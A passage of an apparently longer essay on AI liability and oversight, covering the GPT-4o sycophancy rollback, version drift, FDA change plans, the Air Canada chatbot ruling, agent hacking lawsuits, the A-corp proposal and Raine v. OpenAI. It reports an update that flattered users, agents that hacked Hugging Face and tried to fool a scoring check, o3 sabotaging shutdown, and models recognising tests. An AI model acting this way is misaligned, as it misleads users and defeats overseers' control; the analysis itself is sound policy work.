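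An update process that can repair every copy of a model can also break every copy. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the update had already reached millions of computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Before a developer corrects a model for all its users at once, it has to be confident that the new version is better than the old one.

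## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when a trusted system is replaced

In April 2025 OpenAI was confident enough in a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to release it to everyone at once. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within days OpenAI had to restore the old version because the new one flattered people. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

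OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

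The fault came from training. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers. The model then writes its own answers, a program scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

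An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training rewards flattery even though nobody decided that it should.

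OpenAI had tested the new version before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial had another weakness, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to please the people who give those ratings will probably score well.

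OpenAI already had a written specification of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A law requiring developers to write such a document would not have prevented this update unless it also required them to test for the behaviour the document discourages. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release, and to announce even subtle changes. It did not announce this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

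### What a good record is worth

Law often relies on past conduct. A driver who passes one test may keep her licence for decades, and her insurer sets her premium by her accidents and speeding tickets. An employer that ignores bad references and hires a man with several drink-driving convictions to drive a van may be liable for negligent hiring if he hits someone. American courts generally don't let prosecutors use a defendant's earlier crimes to show that he is the sort of person who would commit this one, but judges count them when they sentence him. For one mid-level offence, the federal sentencing guidelines recommend 33 to 41 months for a first offender and 70 to 87 months for someone with the worst record. The guidelines for companies recommend a larger fine if the company was guilty of something similar in the previous ten years.

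These rules assume that whoever earned the track record is still the one acting. ChatGPT's users had been using a product called GPT-4o for a year, but OpenAI had released five major updates under that name.

Just as 300 faultless answers support a failure rate below about 1%, 3,000 tasks without a failure support a rate below about 0.1%. If failures are independent, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than

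p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If n tasks produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so she would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure to show a rate below 0.01%. Even 0.1% may be too high for a popular system, since it allows up to 1,000 failures in every million tasks.

Such a bound still covers only the version tested and similar tasks. How much of the record carries over to an updated version depends on how often the two versions behave differently. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing language models in use, would measure the proportion of requests for which the outcome changes from one version to the next. Call this proportion D. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the outcome changed, so

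new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + D.

If the old rate is below 0.1% and the versions differ on 2% of tasks, the new rate could be as high as 2.1%. The old record is of little use unless someone inspects the changed outcomes, about 60 in every 3,000 tasks. *RADE* recommends inspection because a change may be an improvement. It also warns that recording only whether the system answered, refused or asked a person for help will miss an answer that has gone from right to wrong.

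Comparing versions is most useful when failures take a long time to appear. A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default, but it can find out in an afternoon which of last year's loan applications a new version of its model would decide differently.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

Differences between versions can be far larger than 2%. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models rate papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from 1 to 4, with 3 or 4 counting as a vote to accept. In one set of 57 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 25 that Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, did not, and no votes changed in the other direction. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points. Chance explains little of this, since rerunning either version on a smaller set of papers changed the vote on only one.

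Part of the older version's record did carry over, since the two versions ranked the 57 papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. A conference could have switched to the new version to rank papers, but a pass mark chosen for the old version would have rejected far more of them if applied to the new one. The new version was stricter but not clearly worse. In reviews that Guo had rewritten in neutral language, it listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with the old version's 12, and another AI model judged that the papers' text supported most of them.

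An update can also break things that used to work, even if it improves average performance. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small open-weight models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On a standard set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved.

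Developers can change a model without changing its name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long conversations with GPT-5 in which another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They reached GPT-5 through an address that OpenAI provides for other companies' software. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour was the reverse of what a different project had found through the same address two months earlier, though differences in method may explain part of the reversal. The address ends in "latest", so its users should expect changes. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports shifts between June and August under a Claude identifier for which Anthropic promises fixed weights and settings. Only one study has reported this, and the cause of the shifts is unclear.

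A model's behaviour also depends on how people reach it and which settings they use. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through its API as in ChatGPT. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that one setting could hide the effects of bad training. He fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A company that tests its model only with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, has no record of how the model behaves without it.

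### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for products that change after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so significant changes generally need a new submission. This approach works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker keeps retraining. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe some changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

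FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies the procedure to devices that use AI. Take a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans (the details here are invented):

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans, for example retraining the program on images from a new make of scanner. In draft guidance for all devices, the FDA asked for only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*.
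2. It writes a protocol for making and testing each change, with the pass mark fixed in advance. The retrained program might have to find at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of its training.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks. Retraining could make the program worse on images from older scanners, so the manufacturer has to explain how it would prevent that.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. Under the U.S. Code, it may approve the plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes.
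5. The manufacturer retrains the program and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. A significant change outside the plan still needs one.
6. The label tells doctors that the device has such a plan and describes the changes made under it.

The statute also limits gradual drift. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the manufacturer of a new device must compare it with the version from before those changes. Otherwise each device could differ slightly from the last until the newest had little in common with anything the FDA had examined.

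Most manufacturers of AI devices have not used these plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, so experience of how well they work is limited. The plans do show that a regulator can supervise changes to an opaque system without prescribing its values. The FDA doesn't need to know how the stroke program reaches its answers, because the manufacturer can check them against confirmed diagnoses.

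Such a plan would be harder to write for ChatGPT, which gives advice on almost anything. A stroke program does one job, and a test of that job covers most of what could go wrong. OpenAI's April update would have passed any plan that took its pass marks from the tests OpenAI was using at the time. A plan would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to test for flattery. It might still have made OpenAI take the expert testers more seriously, if the protocol had stated beforehand what to do when they disagreed with the figures.

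### Running the old and new versions together

People and firms change too. A careful driver can start drinking, and a company with a clean record can appoint a reckless chief executive. The law deals with this through repeated checks. British drivers must renew their licences at 70 and every three years after that, and airline pilots are regularly retested in a simulator. Under 2022 Justice Department guidance, US prosecutors should give less weight to a company's old offences and treat repeated wrongdoing under the same management as a sign of a deeper problem. Hill may be right that AI changes faster than people do, but regulators could check it more often.

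They could also check it more thoroughly, because a developer can run the old and new versions on exactly the same inputs, which no employer can do with a driver and her replacement. Guo needed only a few dozen papers to find a large change in Claude Opus, because each paper served as its own comparison. A developer can also bring back the old version, as OpenAI did in about a day, but an employer can't return a driver to how she was before she started drinking.

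A developer might keep both versions running and send the old one the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, sending requests back to the old version lost about as many correct answers as it recovered, or more. It is hard to know which requests to send back, because no single warning sign worked for every task and every update.

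Comparing versions reveals only the differences that somebody measures. In its April trial, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one, and the results favoured the new version, which it later withdrew. Kaplan found that a single overall score would have missed the shift in his models, because the change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that some models can also recognise a test. Both versions might therefore behave better in a comparison than in ordinary use, just as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in the laboratory. A record of ordinary use is less prone to this problem, but it takes time to build, and new versions can arrive within months. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

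## Air Canada's chatbot and the algorithmic corporation: whom to sanction when software acts

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within days, but withdrawing software does not compensate people who have already acted on its advice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but under the policy on the page it linked to, the airline would not consider such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

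Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. This was his description of the airline's position, though some later accounts treat it as the airline's own plea. He called the argument "remarkable" and wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

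The rest was ordinary negligence. A company must take reasonable care that its statements to customers are accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website less reliable than another. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Rivers decided the case without knowing. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees raised to C$812.02. (The two fares add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

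Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decisions, and an employee presented the airline's case. The facts were also easy. One company ran the website, sold the tickets and had published the correct rule, so nobody had to search for a defendant or argue about what the chatbot should have written.

### Finding a person behind the software

American law would probably have led to the same result. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article from the law firm Dickinson Wright, collects the relevant rules. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that its program acted independently. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind its user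 even if no human reviewed it, so a café owner may have to pay for forty kettles that an AI agent ordered.

California has gone further with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its main provision, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the defence that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The provision does not give victims a new kind of claim, so they must still prove whatever the law they sue under requires. It also does not decide how a developer, a company that modified the model and a user should divide the damages.

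Companies are already trying to settle by contract who is liable when AI makes a mistake. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest AI providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term generally does not stop a victim from suing the provider, because the victim never agreed to it. But it can leave the final cost with a small firm that could not inspect or retrain the model.

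Sometimes a victim cannot tell which person or company an AI agent was acting for. Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop. Under the draft, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), the Federal Trade Commission would also keep a registry of trusted agents, and agents would have to show websites that they had valid authorization. The commission could remove a provider from the registry but could not stop platforms from dealing with it.

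### Hacking without a hacker who meant it

Air Canada could be careless about its website without intending anything, but the main American laws against hacking generally require intent or knowledge. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and it lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. Under the usual rule, a company has the required state of mind only if at least one employee had it.

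That rule is hard to apply to the breaches of 2026. No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face in July, and the company learned of the attack a week after it ended. Independent researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and OpenAI is investigating that attack. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about what its agents did.

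On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST cites AB 316 to block OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. But OpenAI could accept that its agents' acts count as its own and still deny that it knew about them.

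LASST's better evidence concerns decisions made by people at OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports allegations that the company deliberately disabled the classifiers that restrict harmful hacking, then failed to supervise the agents carefully. A court can investigate those choices as it would in any other corporate case, but they look more like carelessness or recklessness than knowledge. To find a violation, the court might have to hold that someone who knowingly launches agents with such abilities also knowingly causes the break-ins that follow, which would stretch the meaning of "knowingly".

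The case could fail before a court reaches this question. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no autonomous hack has harmed it, though it argues that responding to the incident took staff time and money. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST is suing under the state's unfair competition law and wants an injunction to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's computers. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". A negligence or consumer-protection claim would avoid the problem of intent. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law.

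Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the hacking law. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, and Congress had not passed it by 9 November. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but failed to set reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either of them.

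MeriTalk's wording of the rule for operators leaves unclear who has to be reckless. If it is the agent, a court would have to find a state of mind in software. Hawley seems to mean the operator, since he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The rule for developers is clearer and much stricter. Its "reason to know" test is close to the one under which Menlove had to pay for two cottages, but Murphy says executives could go to prison under the bill. The rule resembles the endangerment offences that Gervais and Nay proposed.

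Testing its agents for hacking ability gives a developer knowledge that could make it liable. Skipping the tests would leave it with less to explain, although "reason to know" is meant to cover companies that avoid finding out. How well the bill worked would depend on whether courts treated careful testing as evidence of good safeguards or mainly as evidence of knowledge.

### Thin and thick identity

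All these laws assume that the person they punish can control the AI agent well enough to prevent the harm. Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act in one's interest a principal-agent problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Suppose a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

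Employers manage human agents by offering incentives, monitoring their work and enforcing contracts. Kolt argues that these methods might not work on AI agents, because nobody can interpret their decisions and they act so fast and in such numbers. A commission makes a salesman work harder because he wants the money, but a model may have no use for money. A manager can read a salesman's letters, but not the thousands of messages that a group of agents can send in an hour. Enforcing a contract also achieves little against an agent that owns nothing.

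*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony that supports the point about monitoring. Chris Painter, president of METR, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies use AI to monitor AI. But companies can usually keep a full record and search it later, as the investigators of the July attack did. A later search can't prevent the first harm, but it can help a court decide who was careless. Kolt's own remedies include liability and better ways to see what agents are doing, so he isn't arguing for giving up on human defendants.

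Arbel and colleagues think that human defendants will not be enough. They distinguish "thin" identity, knowing which human is behind an AI's act, from "thick" identity, knowing which AI agent did it. Establishing thin identity resembles the checks banks must make on who their customers are. It will be hard because anyone who uses AI agents has a reason to keep the agents' acts untraceable, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

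To explain why thick identity also matters, Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system in which a Walmart employee commits murder and only Walmart can be punished. Making Walmart liable is useful if a manager ordered the killing or ignored obvious warnings. Usually, though, only the employee knows the plan and can easily prevent the murder by not committing it. Arbel and colleagues believe that AI agents will often be in the employee's position, because users will not know exactly what goals their agents have.

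Punishing an AI agent requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. Now suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her property so that no court can seize it, and the law can deter them only by punishing both. Copies of a model could be like either pair, depending on whether they share goals.

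Arbel and colleagues infer from experiments by Palisade Research that at least some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. In those experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. The inference may be right, but the change from "yourself" to "the machine" made a difference only for o3, and such models are sensitive to wording in many ways unrelated to survival.

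### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Instead of trying to count AI agents, Arbel and colleagues would have the law create a new kind of company and let the agents sort themselves into it. They call it an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it, which ordinary company law does not allow in places such as Delaware, where directors must be human. It would work like this:

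1. A person registers the A-corp. A public registry records the owner and a unique number, and a sale takes effect only when the registry has recorded it.
2. The A-corp acquires assets, such as money, goods and computing time. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued under its own name.
3. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. The law treats whatever the manager signs with that key as an act of the A-corp.
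4. The manager issues limited certificates to other AIs. One instance might be able to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. The manager can set an expiry date or cancel a certificate.
5. A bank or shop that deals with one of these AIs checks its certificate against the registry in a fraction of a second. If the AI has exceeded its limit, the transaction fails, much as a card payment does.
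6. If the A-corp causes harm, the victim can sue it and a court can take its assets. It cannot plead that a subordinate AI exceeded its authority, because the law recognises no AI agent except the A-corp itself.

Arbel and colleagues think that Congress or the states should eventually require A-corps for AI agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check the certificates. They do not expect a voluntary system to be enough, partly because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to ask for its certificate. Tennessee and Wyoming already recognise companies governed by software, but those companies use blockchain systems designed for anonymity, while A-corps would require the opposite.

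Steps 1 and 5 would solve much of the problem of thin identity in ordinary business. They would do less about intrusions, because intruders do not identify themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details they had found, and Hugging Face's computers would not have required an A-corp certificate.

The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would also produce thick identity. It rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, that an AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal. They imagine two copies of Claude, one instructed to book its user a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the A-corp's key. It might let the other copy research taxis to the airport, but if it handed over full control, the Copenhagen copy could spend all the money on a ticket to Copenhagen, and no court would hear the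 complaint. Managers would therefore have a reason to share broad powers only with AIs whose goals they trusted.

Some managers would misjudge this, and their A-corps would run out of money and stop. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave as if they had one stable set of goals. Such an A-corp would avoid harming people because it would lose assets it needed if it did, even if none of the AIs inside it cared about the law. Outsiders would not need to know what those AIs valued, or even how many there were. This proposal goes further than any other in applying the idea that incentives can replace a specification of values to AI systems themselves.

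Selection would favour A-corps that stay solvent, including those whose frauds nobody detects. It would also change behaviour less than it does among human firms, because when a badly run A-corp fails, the weights of its model stay the same and other A-corps may still be using that model. Their behaviour improves only if users move to a better model or the developer retrains this one.

### Would losing money deter a model?

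Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine can deter an A-corp even if training has already fixed the model's weights and the model cannot learn from the fine. The model only has to discover the possible penalty while it is working and calculate that paying would interfere with its goal. The argument is sound on this point. A chess program with fixed weights still protects its queen, because it can calculate that losing the queen would reduce its chance of winning.

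The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that AI agents respond to penalties they only expect, but those agents responded by looking for ways to fool the scoring check that might penalize them. An A-corp that expected a lawsuit might likewise put its effort into hiding the evidence, as Volkswagen's employees did when they deleted documents.

A fine also matters only to an agent with plans for the money. The threat of losing next year's computing budget might influence an AI that manages a warehouse for years, but it would have little effect on an instance that books one flight and then stops running. Lawsuits take years, and by the time a court orders payment, the developer may have replaced the model that was managing the A-corp.

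Arbel and colleagues support their claim mainly with general reasoning about goal-directed systems, and note that even bacteria move towards food and away from poison. But bacteria evolved to detect particular chemicals, so the example does not show that a system that responds to one kind of deterrent will respond to another. Language models are more flexible, since they can read about a penalty that never appeared in their training. Arbel and colleagues have also built an online simulation in which readers can watch models respond to changing legal incentives. It is a useful demonstration, but a model that responds to incentives in a simulation may not do so during a long task in which the law is one of hundreds of considerations.

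The A-corp also depends on the AI's values, because the threat of losing assets deters only an AI that has learned in training to protect resources for later use. AI safety researchers mostly regard this tendency as a danger, because an AI that gathers money and computing power is harder to control. Arbel and colleagues know this and hope to use the tendency as leverage. But a cautious developer might prefer to train a model that doesn't care about money and accepts being switched off, and the threat of losing assets would have little effect on that model.

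### Owners who keep the company poor

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, so that an owner normally loses no more than she has invested. They argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making an owner pay for harm she could not have prevented deters nothing. The second argument is incomplete, because an owner who could not have prevented a particular act could still have used the agent less, or not at all.

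Limited liability also weakens the A-corp's own incentive to be careful. Learned Hand's formula weighs the burden of a precaution, B, against the whole expected loss, P × L. An A-corp with assets A cannot lose more than A, so a manager that cares only about those assets will take the precaution if

B < P × min(L, A).

Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and removes a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000, so a careful person would pay for the precaution. If the A-corp has only $20,000 to lose, its own expected loss is $200, so it will not pay.

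Owners could exploit this by splitting a risky business among many A-corps that hold almost no assets. Something similar happened in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite. A taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One of the cabs injured a pedestrian, who sued the owner. The state's highest court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough to make the owner personally liable.

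Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can make owners pay if they leave an A-corp without adequate capital or use it to hide a fraud, and that courts should do so more readily than they do now. They also accept that unlimited liability might be necessary. These concessions are sensible, but they rely on judges to go beyond cases like *Walkovszky v. Carlton*. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would be more predictable. The risk is smaller for a company like Air Canada, because a business that lets an A-corp speak to its customers would probably still be bound by what the A-corp said.

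An owner can also empty a well-funded A-corp. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that an owner who dislikes how an AI spends money might pay herself all the assets and close the A-corp. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp would prefer to let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But if the owner can withdraw the rest whenever she likes, the AI manager has less reason to protect it.

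### Answers to other objections

Arbel and colleagues deny that they are treating models as people. When they write that an AI wants something, they mean only that it behaves in ways that tend to bring that thing about. This definition is a good answer to the philosophical objection, and it would fit a chess program equally well. Whether models pursue goals steadily enough for penalties to work remains an open factual question.

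Another objection is that an AI might behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful, then turn on people. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, that an AI with a legal way to prosper has more to lose by rebelling, and that other A-corps would defend the order they profit from. The last reply assumes that A-corps would act independently, but if thousands of them ran on one model, they might all turn together. In July, almost all the agents then on the message board joined the attack once it had begun.

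They also consider the fear that successful A-corps would control most of the economy. They answer that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, while governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. They add that voters could ban AIs from critical industries. Both measures assume that rich A-corps would not gain much influence over governments, which is part of what the critics fear.

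Arbel and colleagues name two further problems, a single catastrophic act and criminals who switch identities, but leave both unanswered. An AI that can achieve its goal in one act has no further use for the assets a court would take. Switching identities raises the same problem as the twins. If the AIs running two A-corps share a goal, they are one agent for the purpose of deterrence, even though the registry would list two, because one can break the law for the benefit of both and lose its assets while the other carries on.

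On shared goals, they reply that competition would favour AIs that care mainly about their own A-corp. They also suggest that developers could make models more responsive to the law by training them as managers of A-corps, with rewards and safety limits designed for that role. That training might do more than fines to make the scheme work, but developers would have to do it, and people can already sue developers in court.

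## Raine v. OpenAI: whether lawsuits change what models are trained to do

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Courthouse News describes the case as the first known wrongful-death lawsuit against the company. Adam had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*, the chatbot became his closest confidant, validated his despair, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him die. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

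The complaint makes seven claims. Two allege strict liability, for defective design and for failing to warn users, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. The other three are an unfair business practices claim, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which lets a family bring the claims the dead person could have brought. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

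The Raines say that in 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal with an instruction to help users "feel heard and understood" and to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025 it allegedly removed the subject from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The Raines say OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. A jury could accept that the rules changed and still doubt the motive, because abruptly ending a conversation with someone who mentions suicide may also do harm.

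OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its argument, in a November 2025 court filing, that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said in the filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. California's AB 316 does not rule out this defence, because the defence blames the user and not the software's autonomy. But product law generally expects manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI probably expected users to bring up self-harm, since it had written rules about it.

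The case has moved slowly. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a single judge hear it and similar lawsuits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that Murphy paused them until that judge was in place. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). People are still filing new cases, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October.

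### From a damages award to a model's behaviour

If the Raines win, OpenAI will have to pay damages, which can affect ChatGPT's behavior only indirectly. Harm has to lead to a claim, and the expected cost of future claims has to be large enough to change a company's decision. That decision then has to change what the model is trained to do, the training has to produce the intended disposition, and the disposition has to persist in real conversations. The incentive can weaken at any step.

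Most people who suffer harm never make a claim. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared hospital records in New York State with malpractice claims and found that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. The Raines could sue because they had their son's conversations. A family that cannot get into a relative's account may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

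A claim may also fail. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, so strict product liability might not cover language models. However, a federal judge let such claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2025. The paper says the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation, which is hard to prove when a user was already in distress.

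These losses change Learned Hand's calculation. Let s be the share of victims who sue and w the share of their losses that they recover on average. A company that cares only about damages will take a precaution if

B < s × w × P × L.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents an expected $50 million of harm (the figures are invented). A careful company would pay for it. But if 10% of victims sue and recover half of their losses on average, the safeguard saves the company only 0.1 × 0.5 × $50 million = $2.5 million in damages, so a company that considered only damages would go without it. Damages would have to be 20 times larger to equal the harm. Punitive damages sometimes add to an award, though juries do not set them by this formula. Bad publicity also raises the company's cost of harming people, even if no victim wins in court.

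A company weighs the expected cost of lawsuits against its gains. The Raines allege that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year after the company rushed GPT-4o to market. A company can also reduce its liability in cheaper ways than making the model safer, such as rewriting its terms of use.

If managers decide to improve the model, engineers have to turn "respond well to people in distress" into examples and scores. A scoring program that rewards any answer containing a crisis line's number might teach the model to add the number but otherwise respond as before. Other rewards can outweigh the new one, as users' ratings did in the April 2025 update. Even a sensible target may teach the model a broader or narrower lesson than its designers intended, as emergent misalignment shows.

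The last step can fail even after the training appears to have worked. In "Helping people when they need it most", OpenAI wrote that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) dates the post to the day the Raines sued. The Raines allege that Adam had more than 300 chats a day by April. Testing a model one question at a time would provide little evidence of how it behaves in conversations like his.

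### Doctors whom some patients cannot sue

People respond to liability more directly. A doctor who worries about lawsuits can order an extra test at her next appointment without being retrained. Researchers could measure this response in the US military because active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families could. In civilian hospitals, both groups could sue.

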